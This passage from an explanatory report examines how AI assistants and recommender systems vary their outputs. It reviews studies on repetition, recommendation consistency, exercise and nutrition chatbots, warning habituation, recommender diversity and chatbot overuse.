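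|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target, model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the target's. A model that fits the target closely must therefore repeat itself about as often as the target. The reverse does not hold. If a model swapped the probabilities of risotto and soup, its rate of repetition would be perfect and it would usually recommend the wrong dish.

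Choosing the target is the hard part for an assistant. A survey simulation has an obvious target, but the useful target for a dinner assistant is what one person would want over time rather than what the whole population eats. Few people will supply 3,000 examples of what they want.

Some newer methods build variety into preference training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which favours good but rare replies when selecting training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. A reward for surprise suits a story generator better than an assistant that suggests dinners, because it would discourage suggesting a favourite meal even if the user hadn't tired of it.

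### Remembering what the user has seen

An assistant that keeps a record of its earlier suggestions can give one person variety over time without relying on luck. In the three-dish example at a temperature of 1, ruling out last night's risotto leaves soup with a 73% chance and curry with 27%, the same ratio as before. The record also lets the assistant bring risotto back after a break, which is what someone who gets satiated needs.

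Researchers have mostly tested a simpler version called in-context regeneration, in which the earlier answers stay in the conversation and the user or the software asks for a different one. It works better when the request specifies the kind of difference. Jain and colleagues tested five models, comparing a plain request for a different answer with requests suited to the task, such as asking for a story with a different plot, tone or point of view. The specific requests reduced repetition more on open-ended tasks in all five models.

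In a new conversation, an assistant has no access to its earlier replies unless the product has a memory, and that memory may include only the meals the assistant suggested, not the ones the user ate.

### What kind of difference a task calls for

Before choosing a method, a designer needs to know what should differ between responses. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types, each with its own idea of a meaningful difference. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. A request for any Spanish-speaking country has many correct answers, and so does the roll of an imaginary die. Mathematical problems allow different methods, design problems different solutions, and encyclopedia questions different factual perspectives. Creative writing can vary in its creative elements, and advice in the views it presents.

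Four requests show how much this matters. Paraphrasing is not among the eight types, which Jain and colleagues do not present as complete.

| Request | What can change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | The answer, 9 |
| Put this paragraph in plainer words | The wording and sentence structure | The meaning |
| Write a story about a bear | Plot, setting, tone, point of view | Anything the user specified |
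| Should I stop eating meat? | Which views come up, and in what order | The facts, and the existence of disagreement |

An assistant can count the divisors of 196 by listing pairs, from 1 × 196 to 14 × 14, or by writing 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplying 3 by 3. Someone who did not follow one method may find the other helpful. A paraphrase is the clearest case of surface variation, because it fails if the meaning changes. A request for another story is nearly the opposite case, because new adjectives in the same plot about Elara would not satisfy it.

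Contested questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, are the most difficult case. If five replies each argue a different view, a researcher comparing them will see diversity, but a user normally sees only one reply, and chance decides which view it argues. It would usually be better for each reply to cover the range of views, and the replies could then stay much the same from one request to the next.

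To apply the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues have the model classify the request and then add an instruction that fits the type. They tested this on 344 prompts, with five replies to each. On questions with one right answer, general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, whereas the task-specific instructions kept GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to one. On mathematical problems, the task-specific instructions produced two or three different solution methods, while the general requests did not produce different ones. The approach depends on correct classification. The commercial models classified about 85% of requests correctly, and the smaller open models about half.

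In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of replies were meaningfully different. The judgments of language models that used the taxonomy had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of participants who judged without it, compared with 0.63 for a measure based on shared vocabulary. These results support the taxonomy as an account of which differences people notice, but the participants did not say whether they wanted those differences.

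The study also casts doubt on the idea that variety must lower quality. The drop in quality looked large when a reward model, a program trained on raters' preferences, scored the replies. It was negligible when language models scored each reply against a checklist written for the task. If raters do favour typical text, a reward model will have learned to give unusual replies lower scores, so typicality bias may explain some of the apparent drop. The checklist could equally be too lenient, and only users' own judgements could settle that.

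An assistant that classifies only the request as a whole could vary the wrong part of its reply. When a user asks what to make for dinner, the suggested dish is advice and can change from night to night, but the same reply may give the safe cooking temperature for chicken, which has one right answer.

### Wording instructions in Claude

The simplest way to vary an assistant's outputs is to instruct it to vary them. Companies can do this in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for the website and apps of its assistant, Claude. In October 2024, the prompt said that Claude "varies its language just as one would in a conversation". Many people use Claude, so this kind of deliberate variation is already widespread, but the instruction covers only wording, not the advice Claude gives.

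The prompt of 1 September 2026 is more specific. In *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page with the prompt in English, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The stated reason is that such words sound insincere. Claude should be honest anyway and can simply make its point. Anthropic also tells Claude that every word should contribute something and that clichés usually don't.

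The two instructions address different problems. A general request for varied language could lead a model to replace one empty phrase with another, or to call the same pan a skillet in one step and a frying pan in the next, which would confuse someone following a recipe. A ban can remove overused words without changing clear terms, but it covers only the words on the list. The poetry study suggests that each family of models overuses different words, so the list may need to change with each model. Anthropic does not report testing either instruction on users. The prompts also don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface, so a dinner app of that kind would need its own.

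The 2026 prompt also requires the substance of Claude's answers to stay consistent in places. For example, once Claude has declined to reproduce a song's lyrics, it must keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. If the refusal varied by chance, a user could get the lyrics by asking repeatedly.

### How often product recommendations change

Outside such rules, the substance of an assistant's advice varies a good deal even when nobody asks for variety. In January 2026 SparkToro, an audience research company, published a study of product recommendations with Gumshoe, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers. 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. They ran the prompts 2,961 times in November and December, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI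 Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. The volunteers pasted in identical wording, and the researchers merged different names for the same brand before comparing the lists.

In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a talk about the study, co-founder Rand Fishkin said that a user would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get the same brands in the same order. Press reports often round these figures to 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 and apply them to all the tools together. flipflow's *In AI Recommendations, What Matters Is Appearing Often, Not in Which Position* breaks the figures down, which clears up most of the confusion.

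| Tool | Chance of the same list | Chance of the same list in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.74% | 0.10% |
| Claude | 1.65% | 0.07% |
| Google's AI | 0.81% | 0.28% |

The figure of 124 matches Google's 0.81%, but 1,429 matches Claude's 0.07%. Claude repeated a list more than 1 time in 100, and Google kept the same order more than 1 time in 1,000.

These figures make the recommendations sound more random than they are, because one added or missing brand makes a list count as different. Suppose that ten brands each have a 70% chance of appearing, independently of the others. The chance that two lists both include or both omit a given brand is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The chance that they match on all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%, even though each brand appears in most lists.

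In SparkToro's study, the three most common brands for a prompt appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. When ChatGPT recommended cancer hospitals, City of Hope appeared in 69 of 71 answers but came first in only about a third of them. Answers varied less when there were few options, such as Volvo dealerships in Los Angeles, than when there were many, such as science fiction novels, of which Google's AI named more than 200. Detailed, a website that tracks AI answers, reports an 86% overlap in brands between repeated answers, which named exactly the same brands only 23% of the time. That is far more consistent than SparkToro's result, possibly because the two used different prompts.

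Some of the variation may not be due to chance. The volunteers ran the prompts themselves, so their locations, settings or earlier chats could have affected the answers, as could changes in the web pages that the tools searched. Answers also differ between assistants. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude disagreed about which brands to recommend roughly two-thirds of the time across 215 commercial prompts.

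### When chance looks like a change of advice

If a doctor recommends one hospital on Monday and another on Friday, the patient will reasonably assume that something happened in between, such as a test result coming back. Someone who asks an assistant the same question twice may assume the same when only the random draw has changed. In the three-dish example at a temperature of 1, two requests get different answers 49% of the time although the scores are identical, so a different answer is no evidence that the reasons have changed.

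The mistake does little harm when a user is choosing dinner, but a user choosing a hospital might cancel an appointment because the hospital had dropped from first to fourth on the list. Fishkin raised this worry about cancer care and pointed out that the tools' answers don't show how they weigh survival against comfort or staffing. Without stated criteria, the user can't check whether a new order reflects a better judgement.

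Mode collapse can make an answer seem better supported than it is. Someone who asks a model three times to recommend a hospital and gets the same one each time may feel that they have three opinions in its favour. But they have only received the model's typical answer three times, and the model may repeat it because the hospital's name appears often in its training text.

The SparkToro study counted brands but did not examine what people concluded from the lists, so it is unknown how many users make either mistake. The precautions take little effort, however. An assistant could generate the list several times before replying, show the hospitals that appear nearly every time, and say that their order means nothing. If it has a record of its earlier advice, it could keep to that advice until there is a reason to change it, and then give the reason. When the options are about equal, it could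 say so: "Last week I suggested the other one. Nothing has changed, and I'd still be happy with either."

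## What happened when assistants and recommenders were varied on purpose

Few researchers have varied an assistant on purpose and then followed its users for weeks. The closest test grew out of complaints that an automated exercise counsellor called Laura was repetitive. *Issues in Designing Agents for Long Term Behavior Change* (Bickmore, Schulman and Sidner, 2009) describes studies in which people talked with Laura every day for a month. Her scripts differed from day to day, but most participants found the conversations repetitive at some point, and many lost the motivation to follow her advice. One participant wished that Laura would sometimes change her clothes, and another had been eager at the start "because I thought that every response was a new response".

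That participant had apparently believed that each reply was a new answer to what they had said. If the scripts had been more varied, the participant might have kept believing this, even though it would still have been false.

### An exercise coach with five scripts

The group then tested whether more variety would help. Twenty-four adults aged 55 to 75 wore pedometers and talked with an animated coach called Karen at home, up to once a day. They received $1 for each day they finished a conversation.

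In the fixed version, Karen covered the topics in the same order every day, used the same sentences and stood in front of the same background. She told everyone who met their walking goal, "Congratulations. Looks like mission accomplished on the exercise." In the varied version, the software picked at random from five topic orders, several wordings of each line and five background scenes. This was surface variation, since both sets of scripts served the same purpose.

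Ten people began with the varied coach and 14 with the fixed one. The first phase lasted between 62 and 141 days, and three people left each group. The remaining 18 then swapped versions, and all completed another 126 days. The swap let the researchers compare most participants with themselves.

Participants rated the fixed coach as more repetitive. With the varied coach, they were more likely to have a conversation on any given day and to give the top answer when asked how much they wanted to continue. But they walked less with the varied coach, by an estimated average of 848 steps a day.

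Over time, the wish to continue tended to grow with the fixed coach, although this trend was far smaller than the varied coach's overall advantage. Steps declined in both versions but faster with the fixed coach, so its lead in walking shrank and was below 848 steps in the later months. Even with the varied coach, people walked about 14 fewer steps with each day that passed, or some 1,360 fewer over 100 days, which seems to be a larger drop than the variation caused.

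The researchers offer three possible explanations for the walking result. Hearing the same feedback every day may help people form a habit. The coaching may work less well when people use it more often. Or people may have taken the varied coach less seriously because it seemed more fun.

A second experiment by the group makes the habit explanation look incomplete. Twenty-six people heard the coach tell stories about either its own supposedly human life or a friend's. The scripts differed in little more than their pronouns. People who heard the first-person stories enjoyed them more and talked to the coach more often, but again they walked less. Identical phrasing can't explain that, so a more entertaining coach may distract people from exercise however it entertains them. The two experiments are not independent, though, because 15 of the 26 had already used the system.

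The sample of twenty-four people was also small, and because topic order, wording and background all varied together, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Almost three-quarters of the answers about wanting to continue were already at the top of the scale. The daily dollar was the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain the difference in use, but it may have kept bored people talking. Missing data is a less likely problem. The pedometers stored up to six weeks of steps, so skipping a conversation did not erase that day's walking.

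Still, this is the best direct evidence on deliberate variation in an assistant. Users had more conversations with the varied coach but benefited less from it, so a designer who counted only conversations would have chosen the less helpful coach.

### Rewording by a language model

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, used a language model to reword messages, whereas Karen's lines came from human writers. Their chatbot sent people summaries of their food diaries, such as how their calorie intake compared with their goal. One group received messages built from templates, and another received the same messages rephrased by a small Llama model. A third group also got counselling from a version of the model trained to respond to struggles such as eating under stress. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2024, and 81 of the 87 people who started it finished.

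| Average per person, first week → last week | Template messages (26 people) | Rephrased (27) | Rephrased, plus counselling (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 23.2 → 9.8 | 24.3 → 10.2 | 27.8 → 13.4 |
| Days of use | 5.3 → 4.4 | 5.3 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Distance from calorie goal | 22.0% → 21.3% | 25.4% → 24.3% | 26.7% → 23.4% |
| Positive mood score | 15.5 → 15.4 | 14.8 → 16.8 | 14.3 → 14.3 |

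Rephrasing alone made no notable difference to engagement. People in the first two groups each sent less than half as many messages by the end. The only reliable difference in use was that the counselling group used the chatbot on more days than the template group. The chatbot had offered the counselling group counselling every Friday.

The health results were no better. Li and colleagues compared the three groups in pairs on calories and five nutrients. One of the 18 comparisons was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. The rise in positive mood in the rephrased group was also within the range of chance.

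Before the trial, the team showed pairs of messages to 20 crowd workers, who preferred the rephrased version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. Those preferences didn't lead to more use. People comparing two versions side by side judge the wording, but someone checking their salt intake sees only one version and mostly wants the number.

The trial could have missed an effect of rewording. The groups were small, the templates already varied a little, and the food diary gave the messages new content. Participants also earned weekly vouchers and were told to use the chatbot at least five times a week, so wording was less likely to affect how often they came back. The exercise coach differed on most of these points. Its fixed version never changed a word, the test lasted for months, and most people tried both versions.

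Participants mostly asked for better content. They wanted concrete, tailored suggestions, including meal recommendations, which the team had left out for safety reasons. Many also complained that the chatbot misunderstood them when they made typos or phrased things unexpectedly. In the rephrased group, 59% reported such trouble, compared with 32% of the template group, although the same software interpreted both groups' messages. More natural replies may have made the problem worse by leading people to expect more of the chatbot, but this is a guess.

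### Varying the kind of support

Two replies can have few words in common and still do the same thing. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are dreading a visit from their mother, and it replies with sympathy and three tips. When they say the tips won't work, it replies with more sympathy and three new tips.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tactic used in one reply appeared again in the next. They sorted sentences into ten tactics, such as advice, questioning, paraphrasing and validation (telling people that their feelings make sense). In 322 emotional-support conversations with older models such as GPT-4, the rate was 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in 50 other conversations. Models and humans scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

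Length may explain some of the gap. The human supporters averaged 21 words and two tactics per reply, while a model the team tested later averaged 75 words and 4.7 tactics. If every reply contains nearly half of the ten tactics, many will recur by chance. But Zhan and colleagues also found that the models were much more likely to use a tactic if their previous reply had contained it, while the humans were only slightly more likely to, so length can't explain the whole gap.

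To train a model to vary its tactics, they had it write eight candidate replies at each point in a conversation and rewarded the better ones. The reward combined a quality score, from a program trained on preferences between counselling replies, with a novelty score:

novelty = Σ Q(k) × log [Q(k) / P(k)].

Here Q(k) is tactic k's share of the new reply, P(k) is its share of the previous one, and the sum runs over the ten tactics. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now applied to consecutive replies. The team added 0.1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero, and capped the score at 5.

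If the last reply had two sentences of advice and two of validation, those tactics have shares of 2.1 / 5 = 0.42 each, and the eight unused tactics have 0.02 each. A new reply with the same mix scores 0. Replacing the validation with two questions raises the score to 1.22, and also replacing the advice with two sentences of paraphrase raises it to 2.44. The formula rewards any change of tactic, so the quality score has to prevent bad ones, such as the model answering a grieving person with a story about itself.

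The results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model show what each part of the reward contributed. Another language model rated the empathy of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Version of the model | Empathy | Chance that a tactic recurs |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt that lists tactics already used | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Trained for quality | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Trained for quality and novelty | 4.67 | 0.42 |
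| Trained for quality and many tactics per reply | 3.49 | 0.86 |

Nearly all of the gain in empathy came from the quality score. Training for quality alone made the model more repetitive, and adding the novelty score more than reversed that increase. Rewarding many tactics within a single reply backfired, and the model started talking about itself. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, repetition stayed at 0.51 after training for quality and novelty. A designer who only wants less repetition could try the prompt first, since it worked about as well as the training and costs much less.

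The trained models wrote each reply into an existing conversation, where the user's next message answered someone else's reply. Zhan and colleagues explain that they did not test the models with live users because this would mean asking people to share distressing experiences with an AI, and they want safeguards in place first.

Their evidence that users mind the repetition is weak. It comes from 69 earlier conversations, after which people rated whether they had succeeded in their task, felt engaged, had a positive interaction and would use the AI again. The team compared these four ratings with two measures of variety, and one of the eight correlations was statistically significant. People who saw more repetition were less willing to use the AI again (correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). This result would not be significant after a usual correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below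 about 0.006. All four correlations with repetition were negative, which mildly supports the theory, but the one with task success was only −0.16. The cause could also run the other way, because someone whose problem isn't getting solved may keep restating it and so get the same kind of reply.

### Getting used to a companion

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) followed 19 adults aged 18 to 33 who used an emotional-support companion in daily life, completing 1,093 sessions over 14 days. The average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, on a seven-point scale, whereas it should have fallen if familiarity with an assistant's habits wears people out. How often people used the companion did not reliably change.

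Users' messages became shorter, with the length of their opening accounts falling by an estimated 3.4% a day, or about 36% between the first day and the last. This was partly because users became more skilled at using the companion. One participant deliberately kept the opening short, knowing the companion would ask follow-up questions, and another learned to state their emotion outright to get a better response. Both relied on the companion behaving as it had before. Deliberately varying how it opened conversations could have made that harder.

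One user came to accept "almost identical" replies as they got used to the AI. Another gradually shared less after getting repetitive advice. Six people said the suggestions seemed to come from a fixed pool. One of them was told to spend leisure time alone after a relationship conflict, which would have made things worse. A different suggestion picked at random might have been no better. The companion needed to fit its advice to the problem and remember what the person had already tried.

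The study had no comparison group, and the companion was collecting information about its users, so the small rise in ratings may reflect the companion's better memory of them or their growing skill more than comfort with a familiar pattern. But the study does show that an assistant's replies can become familiar without its ratings falling, at least over two weeks.

### Warnings that change their appearance

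The strongest support for variation comes from research on security warnings. People pay less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation resembles satiation, but it can happen even if the person never enjoyed the thing. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes research in which people's response to security warnings weakened as early as the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

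The main evidence comes from two experiments published in 2018. In the first, 15 people viewed software warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Some warnings always looked the same and others changed in appearance. Brain activity and eye movements showed that attention fell with repetition, but more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The second experiment tested whether people would act on the warnings. The researchers built an app store and asked students to download and review three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were dangerous, including charging purchases to the user's credit card and recording from the microphone at any time. The students had passed a quiz on these four and had been told to refuse any app that requested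 them. The message always had the same design for 55 students and rotated through 16 designs, half of them animated, for the other 47.

Changing the design slowed the decline in refusals of dangerous apps but did not stop it. Both groups began by refusing 87% of them. After three weeks, the students with the fixed design refused 55%, and those with the changing design refused 76%.

This study measured whether people protected themselves, by a standard they had learned beforehand, rather than how long they looked at the screen. The changes to the warning also did not alter its meaning. The result contrasts with that of the exercise coach, where sameness was associated with more walking. One possible reason is that habit helps people keep up a daily walk but harms them when they click through warnings automatically. No study has tested this explanation, but if it is right, it would be more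 useful for designers to ask whether they want the user to act out of habit or to stop and look than to ask whether variety is good in general.

An assistant that helps someone with a nut allergy might attach the same warning to every recipe. After a month, the person may no longer read it. The assistant could change the warning's look or position, or leave it off recipes without nuts, because attention recovers when people get a rest from warnings. Rewording the warning is riskier than changing its colour or layout, because replacing "contains almonds" with "may not suit everyone" leaves out what the person needs to know. Neither experiment involved an assistant, and students who review apps for course credit may click through warnings more readily than someone with a serious allergy.

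### Diversity in recommenders

Experiments on recommenders have far more participants, but they mostly measure what people click, play or watch. The comics experiment described earlier was unusual in asking readers to rate every item.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed each subscriber a shelf of ten podcasts. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country, and the other saw podcasts a model picked based on their music listening. The personal recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.90%.

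The personalised recommendations also appeared to narrow what each listener heard. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is 0 if all of a person's streams fall in one category, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two, and 1.39 if evenly among four. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. But variety across the whole group rose by 5.96%, because different listeners heard different things.

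The experiment varied personalisation, and diversity changed as a result, so it does not show that diversity itself reduces engagement. Most of the extra streams came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and these newcomers may have tried only one or two. Their presence also meant that the two groups of listeners contained different kinds of people, so the entropy comparison is not a clean causal estimate. The experiment measured engagement and the variety of what people played, but not satisfaction.

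Two large video services reported more engagement after trying systems that increased diversity. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, tested the method from *ConAlign* (2026) on its live service. The number of daily users rose by 0.069%, and the number of interests in which a typical user was active rose by 0.097%. The intervals around both estimates only just excluded zero. Watch time and completed plays rose or stayed about the same, which *ConAlign* treats as confirmation that users' immediate experience did not suffer. But watch time and completed plays also measure engagement, and users were not asked about their experience.

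On Facebook, the system in *CAViaR* (2023) raised the main measures of video engagement by 1.7% and daily activity by 1.6%. Its model predicted engagement using information about how similar the videos in a list were. It had no separate diversity goal, so it added variety only where it predicted that people would watch more as a result. This is an efficient way to find out when variety increases watching, but the system would also add variety if that would keep someone watching who was about to go to bed.

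*div2vec* (2020) aims to show that diverse recommendations increase satisfaction. In a two-week test, 21,620 users of the video service WATCHA each received one list of films and programmes chosen by either a standard method or a more diverse one. The paper reports an improvement in satisfaction but infers it from viewing activity, so this test also measured engagement. Someone who watched a second film because the first was dull would count as more satisfied.

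*WatchLens* (2026) describes a study with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. Beside the current video, some participants saw a list from the same category and others saw a list drawn evenly from all five. Those with the diverse list went back to the main feed more often, but about as many people in each group left the platform. The participants with the diverse list may have disliked it, or it may have reminded them that there were other things to watch. The study did not measure satisfaction, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

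### What rose and what fell

The table leaves out the WATCHA test, which resembles the other video experiments. It includes the companion study for comparison, although nobody varied the companion on purpose.

| What varied | What rose | What fell | Measure of user benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise coach's topic order, wording and background | Conversations and the wish to continue | Steps walked | Steps |
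| Wording of nutrition messages | Nothing reliably | Nothing reliably | Diet and mood |
| Tactics in supportive replies (larger model, trained for quality and novelty) | Empathy, as rated by another model | Repetition of tactics | None from live users |
| Nothing on purpose, as users got to know a companion | Helpfulness ratings | Length of users' messages | Users' own ratings |
| Appearance of security warnings | Refusals of dangerous apps, compared with a fixed design | Installations of dangerous apps, on the same comparison | Refusals |
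| Personalisation of Spotify's podcast shelf | Streams, and variety across listeners | Variety within each listener's streams | None |
| Diversity on Kuaishou | Daily users and interests per user, both slightly | No fall in plays or watch time | None |
| Diversity on Facebook video | Engagement and daily activity | – | None |
| Diversity of the list beside a short video | Returns to the main feed | – | None |

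## How variety can hold attention without serving the user

People talked more often with the varied exercise coach but walked less, so variety can raise engagement without helping users more. The experiment could not show why, but research on meals, chatbots, video viewing and online platforms suggests four possible mechanisms. Little of that research tested variation in an AI assistant.

### Eating more because there is more to try

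People tend to eat more when a meal offers more variety, according to *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021), which combined 39 comparisons from 30 experiments. The usual explanation is sensory-specific satiety. During a meal, the food someone is eating becomes less appealing than foods that look, smell, taste or feel different, so a person who has had enough risotto may still want lemon tart.

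The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.405, which is the difference in intake divided by how much intakes usually vary. If intakes follow a bell curve, a random person given the more varied meal would eat more than a random person given the plainer one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if variety made no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.259 to 0.552, so the average effect is unlikely to be zero. But the effect varied widely between experiments, and neither the foods nor the participants' age, sex and weight explained why. The risk of bias was also high.

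Some experiments counted as variety what may have been just extra food. In a 2018 study by Appleton, 56 older adults ate more at a chicken lunch when it came with gravy, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the gravy itself.

Eating more can be good or bad for a person. Embling and colleagues mention studies that used variety to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables, and to help older people with poor appetites eat enough. But variety can also lead people to overeat energy-dense foods. A researcher who measured only the amount eaten could not tell whether variety had helped or harmed the eater.

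An assistant could produce this effect by suggesting meals. If it suggests six small dishes instead of one large risotto, the user may eat more that evening, even if they hadn't intended to. It is less clear that varied replies make people talk more with an assistant, since the exercise coach and the nutrition chatbot gave different results. The food experiments can't show whether surface variation is enough to increase consumption, because Embling and colleagues excluded studies that changed only a meal's labels or presentation. Some of the studies they cite also found no effect when only one sensory characteristic varied.

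The timing of the requests probably matters too. Someone who asks for one dinner idea a day has time to recover from the last dish. Someone who asks for three stories in an hour is more like a diner at a buffet, and variety is more likely to keep them using the assistant longer. This is a guess based on the satiation research, and nobody has tested it on an assistant.

### Unpredictable replies and slot machines

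A gambler may keep playing a slot machine because the next pull might pay out. Some researchers suspect that chatbots hold people in a similar way, because the next reply might be unusually good. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise Shen and Yoon's (2025) analysis of four chatbot features that might encourage addictive use: unpredictable replies, empathetic and agreeable replies, notifications, and replies that appear on the screen at once.

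The first entry is a case of variable reward, a reward whose timing or size is unpredictable. Shen and Yoon based their argument on a design feature that chatbots share with gambling machines, but they did not compare a more predictable chatbot with a less predictable one.

The analogy also requires the replies to vary in quality. If an assistant words the same good recipe in five ways, the user has no better recipe to wait for. Suppose one assistant always suggests dinners worth 6 points out of 10 to the user, while another suggests dinners worth 3 or 9 points with equal probability. Both average 6 points, but only the second assistant offers a variable reward.

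People can have a good reason to ask the second assistant for more suggestions, so repeated requests alone would not show that its unpredictability had hooked them. After a 3, the next suggestion will be worth 6 on average. Someone who asks twice and cooks the better dish can expect 7.5 points, more than the steady assistant ever gives. Asking again after a 9, or asking so often that they ate late and regretted it, would be more suspicious. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with an assistant.

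For their 2026 study of chatbot addiction, Shen and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments from the release of ChatGPT to April 2025. They kept 334 in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. In 109 the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour, in 63 it interfered with other parts of life, and in 45 the person had tried to cut down and failed. The researchers sorted most of the accounts into three types: 125 people were absorbed in role-play, 86 were attached to a chatbot companion, and 13 could not stop asking questions.

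These accounts are good evidence that some people feel unable to control their use and suffer for it. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers selected people who reported the problem. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the features addicted users blame are less common among people who use chatbots happily. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, notes that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. It also quotes the senior author, Dongwook Yoon, calling it "a growing problem", but the study did not measure whether it is growing.

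Other researchers are more wary of the word "addiction". *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) warns that most studies of problematic AI use have assumed that use leads to addiction, and so risk treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. The warning is partly fair here, since many people say they are addicted to things they merely do a lot, but it applies less well to the user who repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app and felt physical pain when doing anything else.

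The Reddit accounts give little support to the slot-machine theory. Shen and colleagues drew on the 2025 list when they sorted the design features that users mentioned, but none of their nine final categories is unpredictable replies. Across the three types, users mentioned customisation in 32 accounts, the chatbot's apparent lack of limits in 27 and its agreeableness in 18. Their main explanation is what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with almost no effort. That is nearly the opposite of a slot machine, where most pulls disappoint. One user with low self-esteem described being hooked on endless compliments at any hour, which is a very predictable reward.

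Unpredictability may still be a reason even though it's absent from these accounts. People may not know why they keep going back, and a gambler might also say they do it because they like to win. But the resemblance to a slot machine isn't enough evidence that random variation makes assistants addictive.

Variety appears in the users' accounts in a different form. One user felt that AI search had harmed their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube, because "the variety of new responses you can get is unmatched". Six role-players mentioned features that let them run many chats at once, so they could restart a story or try another version of a character. Shen and colleagues did not see the usual form of tolerance, in which people need more and more time to get the same effect. Instead, users opened more threads and used the chatbot for more kinds of task.

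This suggests a simpler way for variety to prolong use. A reader who tires of a novel closes it and may go to bed, but a role-player who tires of one story can start another in the same app within seconds, so satiation need not end the session. However, users asked for most of this variety, so the accounts can't show what happens when an assistant adds unrequested variety.

### Switching that makes boredom worse

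A bored person may look for something new and end up more bored. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht tested this in seven experiments with 1,223 participants. They studied digital switching, which means moving between videos or articles, or skipping around within one.

Their first experiment tested whether boredom makes people switch. 140 American adults spent ten minutes watching whatever they liked from a set of eight boring videos, and another ten with a set of eight interesting ones. Half began with the boring set. Every video lasted five minutes, so two would have filled each session. The median participant skipped to the next video eight times with the boring set, enough to go through the whole list once, and four times with the interesting set. The averages were higher, at 9.56 and 6.26, because a few people skipped as many as 56 times.

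In the second study, people expected switching to make them less bored. The next three experiments tested this by controlling whether people could switch between videos, skip around within one video, or switch among YouTube videos. In all three, switching made people more bored. It could also make viewing feel less satisfying, absorbing, and meaningful. People in the YouTube experiment chose the videos themselves, so dull material is an unlikely explanation.

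Tam and Inzlicht attribute the result partly to attention, because people looking for something better are not absorbed in what they have. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports their comparison with a cinema, where viewers know they are there for the whole film and settle into it. Another possible reason is that knowing about the alternatives makes people feel they are giving up more by staying with the current video.

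Task order also mattered in one of the later studies. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires*, people who had switched first seemed to want more stimulation afterwards, and so found the session without switching duller. An order effect within one experiment is weak evidence for a lasting habit, but if the effect does last, an assistant that supplies constant novelty could make users want more of it. *Connected by Boredom*, a systematic review, describes a similar loop in which people who often use digital media to escape boredom begin to turn to it as soon as they feel slightly bored.

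The findings were less conclusive when Tam and Inzlicht used online articles and recruited people from outside universities. This matters for assistants because their replies are usually more like articles than videos. Evidence that boredom causes switching is also mixed. In *Boredom and Media Multitasking*, Drody, Ralph and colleagues (2022) used videos to make some people more bored, then gave everyone a memory task during which they could play an unrelated video. In two experiments, they found no direct evidence that the bored participants used the video more. But the groups were equally bored by the end of the task, so the effect of the first videos may have worn off too soon for a fair test. Tam and Inzlicht avoided this problem by counting skips while people watched the boring videos.

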